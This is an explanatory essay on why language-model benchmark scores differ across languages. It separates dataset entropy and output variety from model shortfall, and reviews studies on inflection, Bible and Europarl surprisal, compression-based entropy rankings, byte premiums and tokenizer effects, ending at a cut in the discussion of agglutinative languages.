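# Comparing language-model benchmark scores across languages when datasets differ in predictability and output variety

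## How the test data shape a benchmark score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It answers questions or translates by producing text to which it assigns a high probability. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items. Each item pairs an input, such as a question or a sentence to translate, with the output that counts as correct. Many benchmarks now exist in several languages, and a model seldom does equally well in all of them. The score gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same task in two languages. If a model scores 80 out of 100 in one language and 60 in another, the score gap is 20 points, but it is unclear what can be concluded from that gap.

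Current models still show gaps of that size. On *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about information-rich images, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 both average about 80.4% across languages. The gap between the best and worst languages is 20.3 points for Kimi and 7.8 for Gemini. In Telugu, Gemini answers 77.3% of the questions correctly and Kimi 64.1%. Both models answered the same Telugu questions, so this 13.2-point difference must come from the models. The 20.3-point gap between Kimi's best and worst languages can't be attributed to the model alone, because the questions and answers also differ between those languages.

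Companies often express the gap between languages as a ratio. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives results on Global-MMLU, a test in 42 languages, as a percentage of the same model's English score. A model that scores 80 in English and 60 in another language would score 75% on this scale. That percentage measures how well the model handles the weaker language only if the two tests were equally hard.

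A gap between a model's scores in two languages has three possible sources. The model may have learned less of one language, for instance because it trained on less text. The language itself may be harder for any model of that design. Or the test data may differ, because one dataset's inputs are less predictive of the right outputs or its outputs vary more. Ordinary scores do not separate these sources. *DEPART* (2026) fitted a statistical model to accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that scores in a given language typically deviate by 8 to 9 points from what the language model and benchmark alone would predict. Properties of the languages, together with their scripts and families, account for 79% of that variation on language-understanding tests and 92% on reasoning tests. But a script or family can coincide with scarce training text or clumsy test translations, and the regression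 would attribute their effects to the script or family, so these figures do not show that the languages themselves are harder. Comparisons that use different items in each language are even harder to interpret because, as *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) points out, they mix the effect of the language with differences in content and difficulty.

Saying exactly how a dataset can lower a score takes a little information theory.

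### Uncertainty before and after the input

Choosing a noun's plural ending from its stem is nearly trivial in English, since most nouns take *-s*, or *-es* after sounds like *sh* and *ch*. It is harder in German. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez, 2020) lists five German options with their shares of the vocabulary: *-(e)n* 48%, *-e* 27%, no ending 17%, *-er* 4% and *-s* 4%.

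The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If Y is the right output and p(y) the probability of each possible value, then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely outcomes make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and a certain outcome makes 0. Uneven odds lower the figure. Five equally likely endings would come to 2.32 bits, while the German shares give about 1.82. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain the drop with a horse race. A gambler who sends a bookmaker the number of one of eight horses needs 3 bits if every horse is equally likely. If half the bets go to one favourite, a quarter to the next horse and so on down to four outsiders at 1 in 64, short codes for the favourites bring the average message down to 2 bits, which is also the entropy.

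H(Y) is the output entropy, the uncertainty about the right output before anyone looks at the input. Once the input X is known, some uncertainty may remain. This is the residual entropy:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x)

The difference between the two is what the input tells about the output. Its technical name is mutual information, and input signal is a plainer one:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

### Three small datasets

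Three hypothetical languages each have their own plural test. Dataset A has two equally common endings, and the stem determines which is correct. Dataset B has four equally common endings, and the stem narrows them to two that are equally likely. Dataset C, like A, has two equally common endings, but the stem doesn't help predict which is correct.

| Dataset | Output entropy | Residual entropy | Input signal | Best accuracy without the stem | Best accuracy with the stem |
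|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| B | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 25% | 50% |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

A model that has learned everything there is to learn scores 100 on A and 50 on B. The stems of A and B carry the same input signal, 1 bit, and the model uses all of it in both cases. The 50-point gap comes from the extra bit of variety in B's outputs, which the stems don't help predict. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had half-learned the second language.

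B and C show the opposite problem. Their ceilings are equal, so a model that reaches both earns the same score. On B, however, reading the stem doubled its chance of answering correctly, while on C it could have given the same ending every time. A score can also be high when the input is uninformative. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, note that where input and output are independent, accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common answer, and that this share varies between datasets. If one of C's endings covered 90% of the nouns, a model that ignored the stem could score 90, while the best possible model on B would still score 50.

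Bits of entropy do not convert into accuracy points at a fixed rate, because the best possible accuracy on an item is the probability of its most likely answer, whereas entropy depends on the probabilities of all the answers. *Language Models* (Lascarides, 2020) works through a distribution in which one outcome has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each. Its entropy is 1.36 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, but always guessing the most likely outcome is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin. One dataset can therefore have both higher residual entropy and a higher accuracy ceiling than another, and calculating the ceiling requires the probabilities themselves.

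### The model's own share

The discussion so far has assumed perfect models. For real models, the basic quantity is surprisal, −log₂ q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the true output y for input x. An output given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The average surprisal over the true outputs is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits per output needed to encode them using the model's probabilities.

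Cross-entropy splits into a part that belongs to the data and a part that belongs to the model. For a single input x, with p for the true probabilities, it is

−Σ p(y|x) log₂ q(y|x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x) changes nothing and gives

−Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The first sum is the entropy of the output for that input, and q does not occur in it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), the extra bits that the model pays for having the wrong probabilities. It cannot be negative: ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero, and D is that sum with its sign reversed, in bits. It reaches zero only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Averaged over all inputs,

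cross-entropy = H(Y|X) + the model's average shortfall D(p‖q)

In the plural test, suppose a mediocre model of A always gives the right ending a probability of 0.8. Its cross-entropy is 0.32 bits, all of it shortfall. A perfect model of B gives each of the two remaining endings a probability of 0.5. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, which is about three times as bad a score, even though none of it is shortfall.

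In language modelling, the input is the preceding text and the output is the next piece of text. Papers on it usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy. Jurafsky and Martin describe perplexity as a weighted branching factor, so a model that splits its probability equally among three words at every step has a perplexity of 3. The two models just compared have perplexities of 1.25 on A and 2 on B. Perplexity has the same problem as cross-entropy because it only changes the scale.

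Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, apply the same split to whole languages. A model's loss on a language equals the entropy of that language's text plus the divergence, so the entropy is a floor on the loss for a model of any size. They trained models on web text in 39 languages. One training method gave extra weight to whichever language had the highest loss. A variant first subtracted from each language's loss the loss of a separate model trained only on that language, as a proxy for the floor. In raw perplexity, the plain method did better on its worst language, at 35.1 against 50.7. Relative to the single-language models, the variant did better, with its worst language 169% above the reference against 287% for the plain method. Michel and colleagues treat the floor as a property of the language, but the formula doesn't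 establish that, because p describes the text that was collected, and two web crawls can differ in many ways besides language.

Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, list some of it: topic, meaning, style and information density. If a model has higher surprisal on one language's version of a sentence, they write, either that version contains more information or the model predicted it less well. Lascarides puts the difficulty to students as a quiz. A model has a cross-entropy of 5.2 on some corpus; is that good? There is no way to tell, since the corpus may be easy or the model may be good. For two languages, the trouble is plain from the subtraction:

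difference in cross-entropy = difference in data entropy + difference in model shortfall

Only the left side is observable, because nobody knows the true probabilities of real text. A better model brings cross-entropy closer to the floor without revealing how far away the floor still is. (Cross-mutual information, a model's cross-entropy without the input minus its cross-entropy with it, is one attempt at a way round.)

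The lowest perplexity a model can reach may differ between two texts even when their content is the same. The experiments in *Anything Goes?* (2025) included a version of English in which noun phrases always followed the language's typical word order. Models reached a lower perplexity on this version than on ordinary English, although the texts matched in content, probably because fixing the order removed some variety. The paper identifies this unplanned result as a possible confound, since even if models learned every language equally well, perplexity would still be lower for the language with less entropy.

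### German and Czech nouns

The invented datasets have a fairly close counterpart in real measurements. In *Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning*, Williams, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured how much a noun's gender, spelling and meaning reveal about its declension class, the pattern of endings it takes in the singular and plural. They used 2,672 Czech nouns in 13 classes and 3,684 German nouns in 16. The remaining uncertainty, in bits, was as follows.

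| Known about the noun | Czech | German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Gender | 1.35 | 2.17 |
| Gender and spelling | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| Gender, spelling and meaning | 0.37 | 1.50 |

Before any input is given, uncertainty about the answer differs by only 0.13 bits between Czech and German. The gap grows to 1.13 bits when all the clues are given, because they remove about 2.4 bits of uncertainty in Czech but only 1.4 in German. Counting the possible answers would not have revealed this difference.

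The German figure of 1.50 may not come entirely from the data. Williams and colleagues computed the first two rows from simple counts, but for the others they trained small neural classifiers and measured cross-entropy on nouns held back from training. Those figures are upper bounds because they include the classifiers' shortfall as well as the residual entropy. The researchers also caution that the two languages' estimates are not fully comparable because they trained the classifiers on different amounts of data, although German's larger set should have helped it.

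An older experiment shows how far a classifier can fall short of the best score the data allow. In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn had three simple classifiers predict the plural class of unseen German nouns from only the sound of the singular. The classifiers scored 71.0%, 75.0% and 83.5%. The best possible score therefore cannot be much below 83.5%, so about 12 of the 29 points the weakest classifier lost were due to the classifier itself. A researcher who tested only that classifier could easily have attributed all 29 to German.

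Linguists usually hold that the plural of a new German noun is not fully predictable. According to the survey in *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021), gender, syntax, sound and meaning together do not fully predict the plural class, and native speakers struggle with nouns they have never heard. A dictionary gives the plural of nearly every existing noun, however, so a model that has memorised the dictionary has almost no uncertainty left about those nouns. Mutual information measures everything that a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power could learn from the spelling. The portion that a given family of models can extract, called usable information, may be much smaller.

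### Two kinds of output variety

A dataset's outputs can vary because different items have different answers or because a single item has several acceptable answers. Variety between items does not lower the maximum score if the input determines which answer is correct. All of dataset A's output entropy is of this kind, so its ceiling is 100%. Variety within an item remains after the input is known and is part of the residual entropy. If the answer key lists only one answer per item, a model loses points when it gives a different acceptable answer.

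McCurdy and colleagues found clear variety within items when they asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns, such as *Bral*. For the nouns that rhymed with real German words, 45% of the responses ended in *-e*, 25% in *-(e)n* and 17% in *-er*. For nouns without such a rhyme, the shares were 45%, 35% and 7%. But when the same speakers rated the candidate plurals from 1 to 5, they rated *-(e)n* higher than *-e*, by 3.73 to 3.53 for the rhyming nouns. The answer key would therefore change from *-e* to *-(e)n* if a test writer based it on ratings instead of responses. A model that always answered *-e* would match about 45% of the responses, even though all its plurals might be good German.

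Residual entropy can also arise when the input leaves out a fact that determines the answer, and this cause looks identical in the scores. The German noun *Band* has the plural *Bände* if it means a volume of a book, *Bänder* if it means a ribbon and *Bands* if it means a group of musicians. Each use has one right answer, but the bare stem does not show which use is meant. Adding the article or a sentence of context fixes this. Where several answers are acceptable, the fix is to accept them all. If both of the remaining endings in dataset B are good, a key that lists both raises the ceiling from 50% to 100% without any change to the model or the language. But if only one is good and the stem fails to show which, accepting both gives credit for wrong answers.

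### Tokens, characters and bytes

Bits per output make sense when the output is one plural ending. For running text, the evaluator has to choose whether one output is a token, a character or a byte, and languages differ in how they divide into these units for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Most language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A character is a single written sign. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and in the usual encoding a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Telugu or Chinese character three.

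Suppose a model needs 60 bits in total for an English sentence and 60 for its translation, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the English into 10 tokens and the translation into 20. The English then averages 6 bits per token, a perplexity of 64, and the translation averages 3, a perplexity of 8. The translation looks far easier to predict, even though the model assigns both sentences the same total probability. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin restrict comparisons of perplexity to models with identical vocabularies. But even a shared vocabulary, as in this example, can split two languages into pieces of very different size.

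Dividing surprisal by characters or bytes removes the tokenizer's effect on the comparison but makes the result depend on the writing system. A Chinese character usually carries more information than a Latin letter, and the same content can take many more bytes in one language than in another. The ratio between these byte counts is called the byte premium, and *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) used it to compare amounts of training text. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that differences in measured entropy between languages largely reflect such choices of representation, including word length and spelling, and reveal little about how learnable a language is. When sentences match in content, their summed surprisal can be compared without dividing, and here it is 60 bits for both.

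## The view that some languages are harder to model

Finnish often uses one word where English uses three or four, and Czech allows almost any order of subject, verb and object. Either feature might make text harder to predict, however much of it a model is trained on. If so, part of the score gap between languages would remain even after researchers equalised the training text and matched the test items.

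### Inflection in the European Parliament

The best-known early support for this view comes from Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*. They used Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches with aligned translations in 21 languages. Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian are Uralic, and the other 18 are Indo-European. For each language, they trained two models on about 80% of the utterances and tested them on about 10%. One was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word or letter from counts of short sequences. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, which worked one character at a time. Transformers have since replaced both, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the design.

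Both models had to predict every character of the text. Many older models replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which is easy to predict and would have made languages with many rare word forms seem easier to model.

The researchers also needed a unit that treats spelling systems alike. Czech *puč* and German *Putsch* are the same word with the same sound, but the German spelling has twice as many letters. If a model needs 12 bits for either, the Czech word costs 4 bits per character and the German one only 2. Cotterell and colleagues therefore divided the surprisal of every translation by the length of the English version:

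bits per English character = summed surprisal of the utterance / (characters in its English version + 1)

The extra 1 stands for the end of the utterance. The denominator is the same for all 21 languages, so the measure ranks them exactly as summed surprisal would, and choosing another reference language would only rescale the figures. Dividing by each language's own character count can change the ranking. By that measure, French looks easier for the LSTM than English, with 0.78 bits per character compared with 0.85. Measured per English character, French rises to 0.92 bits and looks harder than English.

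They measured inflection by counting the grammatical categories, such as plural or past tense, that each language marks by changing a word's form. Selected LSTM results follow for the ordinary text and for a version with every word in its dictionary form.

| Language | Inflectional categories | Bits per English character, ordinary text | Bits per English character, dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
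| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Danish | 15 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Czech | 195 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Across all 21 languages, the rank correlation between how inflected a language is and how hard it is to model was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. When dictionary forms replaced the inflected words, the correlation fell to −0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. The standard deviation in difficulty between languages also fell, from 0.065 bits to 0.039. Finnish had been much harder to model than English but became easier than English with dictionary forms.

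This is good evidence that the endings matter, but it doesn't show why, because stripping them also removes information. A Finnish sentence in dictionary forms often no longer marks who did what to whom, whereas English keeps much of that in its word order and prepositions, so the two stripped texts no longer match in content. German's difficulty is also hard to explain by its endings, since it is harder to model than Czech but has a fifth as many categories.

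Cotterell and colleagues left open two explanations for the extra bits. Inflectional endings may carry information that nothing else in the sentence predicts, which would raise the entropy of the text itself. Or the endings may be predictable in principle, as when subject and verb both mark the plural, in which case the extra bits would come from the models' failure to learn the pattern.

### Word entropy and translation scores

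Translation offers a second argument for the view. An English-to-German translator has to turn *the* into *der*, *die*, *das*, *dem*, *den* or *des*. If all six were equally likely, the choice would carry 2.6 bits of information. A German-to-English translator has no such choice, because all six become *the*. Bentz and Alikaniotis (2016), in *The Word Entropy of Natural Languages*, proposed that translating into a language with higher word entropy is harder for this reason. They estimated the entropy of 1,001 languages from Bible translations by measuring the length of the word sequences that recur in each text, since longer repeats indicate that the next word is more predictable.

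They then compared their estimates with BLEU scores that Philipp Koehn had published for a statistical translation system covering 11 European languages. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Finnish has an entropy of 8.35 bits per word and English 6.32. Koehn's system scored 21.8 from Finnish into English and 13 from English into Finnish. Across all language pairs, the ratio of the source language's entropy to the target's correlated with BLEU at r = 0.58, so the ratio accounts for about a third of the variation in scores.

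That is a respectable correlation for such a simple predictor, but word entropy measures only the variety of the output, and a translation system also has the input. A perfect system is limited by the residual entropy, which is the uncertainty left once the input is known. This may be low even when the target language has many word forms. In German, for example, the source sentence and the grammar together usually determine whether *der* or *den* is correct. BLEU also gives no credit for the right Finnish noun in the wrong case, and English has fewer endings to get wrong. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because BLEU is stricter in richly inflected languages.

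### Rankings that agree across 41 collections

Both arguments so far rest on a few kinds of text. *A large quantitative analysis of written language* (Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer, 2023) draws on a much wider range, with over 6,500 documents in 41 multilingual collections, totalling about 3.5 billion words in 2,069 languages. The collections included Bibles, film subtitles, laws, news and Wikipedia articles. Some of the texts were translations of one another, and others were only similar in content.

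Koplenig and colleagues used a file compressor as their language model. It predicts each symbol from up to 32 preceding ones and stores only the information the prediction missed, so predictable text makes a small file. The compressor's predictions improve as it processes more text, which makes short texts look harder to predict than long ones. To correct for this, they compressed longer and longer stretches of each text, fitted a curve to the results and estimated the level at which it would flatten out. They took that level as the entropy per word or per character.

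They reasoned that if all languages were equally complex, any ranking within one collection would be noise, and rankings from two collections would agree no better than chance. The rankings by entropy per word had an average correlation of 0.67 over 764 pairs of collections, and 96% of the correlations were positive. The average for entropy per character was 0.55. Restricting the comparison to fully parallel collections raised the averages to 0.69 for words and 0.61 for characters.

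The agreement also holds with a stronger compressor than the simple one. When the researchers compressed one Bible collection with a program that combines thousands of predictors through neural networks, the resulting per-word ranking of languages correlated with those from the other collections at 0.80 on average. Inflection does not fully explain the agreement. When they reduced the words in 16 translations of the European constitution to dictionary forms, the average correlation with other collections was still 0.57. A language that is hard to predict per word in legal text therefore tends to be hard to predict in subtitles too, which the quirks of a single dataset cannot explain.

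### A difficulty score for each language

The main setback came from largely the same group that had made the case for inflection. Mielke and colleagues tried in 2019 to repeat the 2018 result on a wider sample of languages, using the Bible because few texts exist in so many languages. But many Bibles lack some verses, which makes comparing totals or averages misleading, because a language whose Bible lacks the hard verses will look easy.

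Their solution was to estimate two quantities together: how much content each sentence has and how difficult each language is. The surprisal y of sentence i in language j is

y = n × exp(d) × exp(ε)

Here n stands for the sentence's content and depends only on the sentence, while the difficulty d depends only on the language. The last term, ε, is random variation, for example from an unusually wordy translation. The exponential of d is a multiplier, so a language whose d is 0.1 higher needs about 10% more bits for the same content.

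Suppose that language B needs 10% more bits than language A, and that each lacks one of three sentences. Ignoring random variation, the surprisals might be these:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 40 | 60 | missing | 50 |
| Language B | missing | 66 | 110 | 88 |

The averages make B look 76% harder. The model instead estimates the ratio from sentence 2, which both languages have, as 66/60, or 1.1. At that ratio, sentence 3 would have had a surprisal of 100 bits in A. With real data, no single sentence determines the ratio, so the model is fitted by finding the contents and difficulties that best explain all the observed surprisals together. Two languages with no sentences in common can still be compared through a third language that shares sentences with each.

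A refinement deals with length. A long sentence involves many small choices by the translator, and these partly cancel out, just as the share of heads varies less in 20 coin tosses than in 10. Mielke and colleagues therefore let the variance of ε shrink as content grows:

variance for sentence i = ln(1 + (exp(σ²) − 1) / nᵢ)

This equals σ² for a sentence with one unit of content and approaches zero for very long sentences. On Europarl, the refined version predicted unseen surprisals best. The method assumes that translations are missing at random, and it tolerates gaps only in the test text, so the language models had to train on the same verses in every language.

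The final Bible sample had 25,996 verses, 106 Bibles and 62 languages from 13 families, including the constructed languages Esperanto and Klingon. Adding the 21 Europarl languages, 14 of which were already in the Bible sample, brings the total to 69 languages. The models were again recurrent networks, one that processed characters and one that processed word pieces built by merging frequent letter sequences.

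Inflection no longer predicted difficulty. On the same 21 Europarl languages and with the same counts of inflectional categories as in 2018, the rank correlation was 0.09 for the word-piece model and 0.11 for the character model. Finnish, an extreme case in the earlier data, was much easier for the better-tuned models, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few such outliers had produced the 2018 result. Average distance between grammatically linked words had correlations of about 0.5 with difficulty, but these were not significant after correction for testing many features. Neither the usual order of subject, object and verb nor the preference for prefixes or suffixes had a significant effect.

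Two much cruder statistics predicted difficulty better. On the Bibles, the number of distinct word forms in the training text was a strong predictor for the word-piece model. The length of the text in characters predicted difficulty for the character model, but only very weakly for the word-piece model. The word-piece model had to learn more pieces in languages with more word forms, and the researchers suggest that the Bible was too small for it to learn them all.

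This doesn't entirely rule out inflection as a source of difficulty. Languages with more inflectional categories tend to have more word forms, and on Europarl the two counts correlate at about 0.7. Mielke and colleagues concede that the 2018 claim "may very well hold true after all", but they could not test it on the Bible data because nobody had counted the inflectional categories of most of those languages.

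The ranking of languages is a bigger problem for the view. German was the hardest for both models, but almost every other language changed places when the researchers switched from characters to word pieces. If difficulty depended only on the language, the ranking should have stayed the same. Even German's position depends on the test, since *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) describes a choice of data split that would make German look easier than English. The differences are also modest. The standard deviation of d across the Bibles was 0.076 for the word-piece model, or about 8% in bits, and 11 German Bibles differed from one another by 0.05.

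Mielke and colleagues removed one worry about the Europarl results, that translation might have made languages other than English look easier than they are. Translators are often said to simplify, and many of the original speeches were in English. The researchers estimated separate difficulties for native and translated sentences in eight languages, and native sentences first came out about 2.7% harder. But the models had been trained mostly on translations, so they fit that style better. When the researchers trained models on equal parts native and translated text, balancing ten languages one at a time, the difference was −0.004, with an uncertainty of 0.022, so translated text, though different from native text, was no easier to predict.

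### What a stable ranking proves

Linguists long assumed that all languages are equally complex, reasoning that a language that is elaborate in one respect is simple in another. There is good evidence for such trade-offs. *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object* found that, among almost 1,000 languages, those that convey more through word order convey less through word structure, with Mandarin at one end and Greenlandic Inuktitut at the other. But these trade-offs need not balance exactly. *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families* found that total entropy varied across eight languages while the part due to word order stayed nearly constant, which would mean the variation comes from elsewhere. This second study covered too few languages to weigh against the first, and the two measured word order differently.

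The agreement between Koplenig's 41 rankings is strong evidence that languages differ consistently in entropy per written symbol. The difference may come from writing conventions, which stay the same across collections. In a set of United Nations documents, Chinese had an entropy of 3.03 bits per character, at least twice that of any of the other five languages, but per word it was in the middle of the range. Chinese would rank near the top by characters in any collection because of its script. Koplenig and colleagues repeated the analysis for texts in the Latin alphabet, where the average correlation was 0.67 for words and 0.46 for characters. Script therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement, but languages that share the Latin alphabet still differ in where they put spaces. German writes compounds as one word and English usually writes them as several, in both laws and subtitles. When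 the researchers compared a word ranking from one collection with a character ranking from another, the average correlation fell to 0.38.

The choice to measure entropy per symbol matters even more. As with bits per token, a language can have higher entropy per word in every collection and still need no more bits for a whole message, because it uses fewer words. In *Human languages trade off complexity against efficiency* (2025), Koplenig, Wolfer and colleagues report that languages with higher entropy per symbol tend to need shorter texts, which they interpret as compensation. A benchmark that scores whole answers may therefore show no gap between two languages that differ reliably in entropy per word.

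A compressor's results also reflect its own weaknesses. If it handles long words badly, it will do so in every collection, and the language rankings will agree for that reason. The test with the stronger compressor makes it less likely that a defect in the first one explains the agreement, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that both share.

It is also debatable whether predictability is what linguists mean by complexity. Koplenig and colleagues simulated two languages with the same five consonants and five vowels. In the first, every syllable was one consonant and one vowel. The second allowed certain consonant clusters and final consonants, so its grammar would need more rules. Yet the second was slightly easier to compress, and clearly easier once one vowel dominated the later syllables, because restrictions on which sounds can follow others help prediction. *Productivity and Predictability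 for Measuring Morphological Complexity* similarly reports languages that are complex on one measure and simpler on another.

Research on speaker numbers counts against using inherent difficulty to explain today's benchmark gaps. Koplenig and colleagues found higher entropy in languages with more speakers. Their data also hinted that such languages would be quicker to learn, but in *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, Koplenig and Wolfer (2023) tested models ranging from n-grams to deep neural networks on 1,293 languages and found that they tend to be slower to learn. Yet models generally do best on benchmarks in languages with plenty of training text, and those tend to have many speakers. If inherent difficulty drove the scores, models should do worst in these languages, so other influences must outweigh any inherent difficulty there.

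### Evidence from transformers

Research on current models has not revived the simple claim that inflection makes a language harder to model. The 2026 review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* treats inflection as harmful mainly in combination with modeling choices such as tokenization. For example, languages with many case endings have higher surprisal under standard tokenizers, but splitting words at the boundaries of their endings narrows the gap. The review concludes that performance gaps between languages rarely reflect inherent difficulty.

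A cleaner way to study difficulty is to change the language while keeping its information fixed. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, did this by shuffling the words of ten European languages from Europarl. They chose one rearrangement for each sentence length and applied it to all sentences of that length. The probability of choosing a given rearrangement was proportional to

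exp(−θ × number of swaps)

where a swap exchanges two neighbouring words and the count is the fewest needed to restore the original order. A large positive θ leaves sentences almost intact, zero makes every order equally likely, and a large negative value reverses them. Since the rearrangement is fixed, a reader who knew it could recover the original text, and the entropy hardly changes. Any clear rise in surprisal is therefore the model's own shortfall.

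The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 650,000 sentences per language. Surprisal rose in every language as word order became less regular, and it was highest around θ = 0. Reversing the sentences made little difference. A language can therefore be harder for a transformer to model without containing more information. This is the best support in recent work for the idea that structure itself affects difficulty. But the usual division of languages into free and fixed word order explained little. As a group, Czech, Finnish and other languages with freer order were no less affected by shuffling than English or French.

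Vocabulary predicted the results much more closely. The predictors included the share of the text that the 100 most common words cover, the number of distinct words, and the average length of words and sentences. A regression fitted to nine languages was used to predict the surprisal of the tenth. It explained 97% of the variance over all languages and degrees of shuffling. Holding the degree of shuffling fixed is a fairer test of differences between languages, and there it explained an average of 79%.

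Mayer Martins and colleagues think this could reconcile the 2018 and 2019 studies, because word counts may just be a finer measure of inflection and related properties than grammatical labels are. That seems plausible, but ten European languages are little evidence for it. The researchers also measured surprisal per token, with a separate tokenizer for each language, so the link between vocabulary and surprisal may partly reflect how the tokenizers split words. The effect of shuffling words within a language is less open to this problem, because moving whole words doesn't change the tokens.

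Tests of large translation models also give the view some support. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tower+, a language model further trained for translation. They translated from seven languages into 52 and scored the output by the short character sequences it shared with human translations. They then checked whether the target language's grammar still predicted the scores after allowing for the source language, the amount of web text in the target language, shared script and family relationship.

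Grammatical features had a limited effect on the scores of Tower+ and NLLB-200. Both models scored lower in languages that tend to put the main word of a phrase last, as Turkish does with its verbs. A more varied vocabulary, used as an indicator of rich inflection, clearly lowered Tower+'s scores but had no significant effect on NLLB-200's once the regression included word order. For Tower+, the source language and official support for the target language together explained 45% of the variance in scores. Adding web text, script and family relationship raised this to 67%, and adding word order and vocabulary variety raised it to 71%.

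Those last four points may understate the role of grammar, because features added to a regression last can explain only the variation that the earlier features left unexplained. The statistical significance is probably overstated, because the 364 language pairs covered only 52 target languages, each with the same grammar in all seven of its pairs. Hirak and colleagues also had to estimate the amount of training data from a general web crawl, which they call a very rough approximation. If languages that put the main word last had less training text than the crawl suggests, the regression would have attributed the effect of the shortage to their grammar.

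## The view that training data and text encoding are unequal

Many researchers hold that languages are about equally learnable and that most of the score gap between them comes from how developers build models. Developers train models on less content in some languages than in others, and tokenizers split the text of those languages into less useful pieces. If this view is right, training on equal content in each language and splitting the text equally well should close most of the gap without any change to the test.

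### Equal megabytes, unequal content

Developers often report the size of their training data in bytes, which can be misleading when comparing languages. In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) used translated text to measure how many bytes different languages need for the same content. Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10, meaning it needs about five times as many bytes as English. So 100 megabytes of Burmese text holds only about as much content as 20 megabytes of English.

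The premium is the product of two ratios:

byte premium = (bytes per character / English bytes per character) × (characters needed / characters English needs)

Chinese needs far fewer characters than English, which offsets much of the extra bytes from its three-byte characters. Burmese characters also take three bytes, so a premium of 5.10 means that Burmese needs at least 1.7 times as many characters as English.

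Arnett and colleagues computed premiums for 1,155 languages. The values from three large collections of translations correlated above 0.9, so the premium depends little on the choice of text. But byte counts overstate the inequality. Compression with gzip shrinks a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7, because many of the extra bytes are predictable. For example, every Burmese character starts with the same byte, which takes up storage but gives a model almost no information.

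Arnett and colleagues also checked whether correcting for the premium helps predict multilingual models' benchmark scores in each language. The corrected amounts of training text predicted scores better than the reported amounts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

### Three explanations for one gap

The best-known evidence that the correction matters comes from Arnett and Bergen's *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, which compares agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages chain together endings that have one meaning each. For example, Turkish *arabaları* ("the cars" as a direct object) consists of *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). In fusional languages, one ending combines several meanings, as in Spanish *habló* ("she spoke"), where *-ó* marks past tense, third person and singular.

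Arnett and Bergen first confirmed that models do worse on agglutinative languages. Their largest sample had 1,989 small models, each trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens in one of 252 languages. Morphological type helped predict perplexity even after the researchers controlled for model size, number of tokens and language family. Multilingual models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 also had lower benchmark scores in agglutinative languages. The researchers then tested three possible causes.

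One proposed explanation for why language models perform worse on agglutinative languages was that tokenizers split their words in the wrong places. For example, splitting *books* into *boo* and *ks* instead of *book* and *s* hides the plural ending. Arnett and Bergen scored tokenizers for 22 languages, half of them agglutinative, by how often a split fell on a chosen boundary between meaningful parts. The average was 66.3% for agglutinative languages and 53.3% for fusional ones, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were correct. The scores also had no significant correlation with perplexity.

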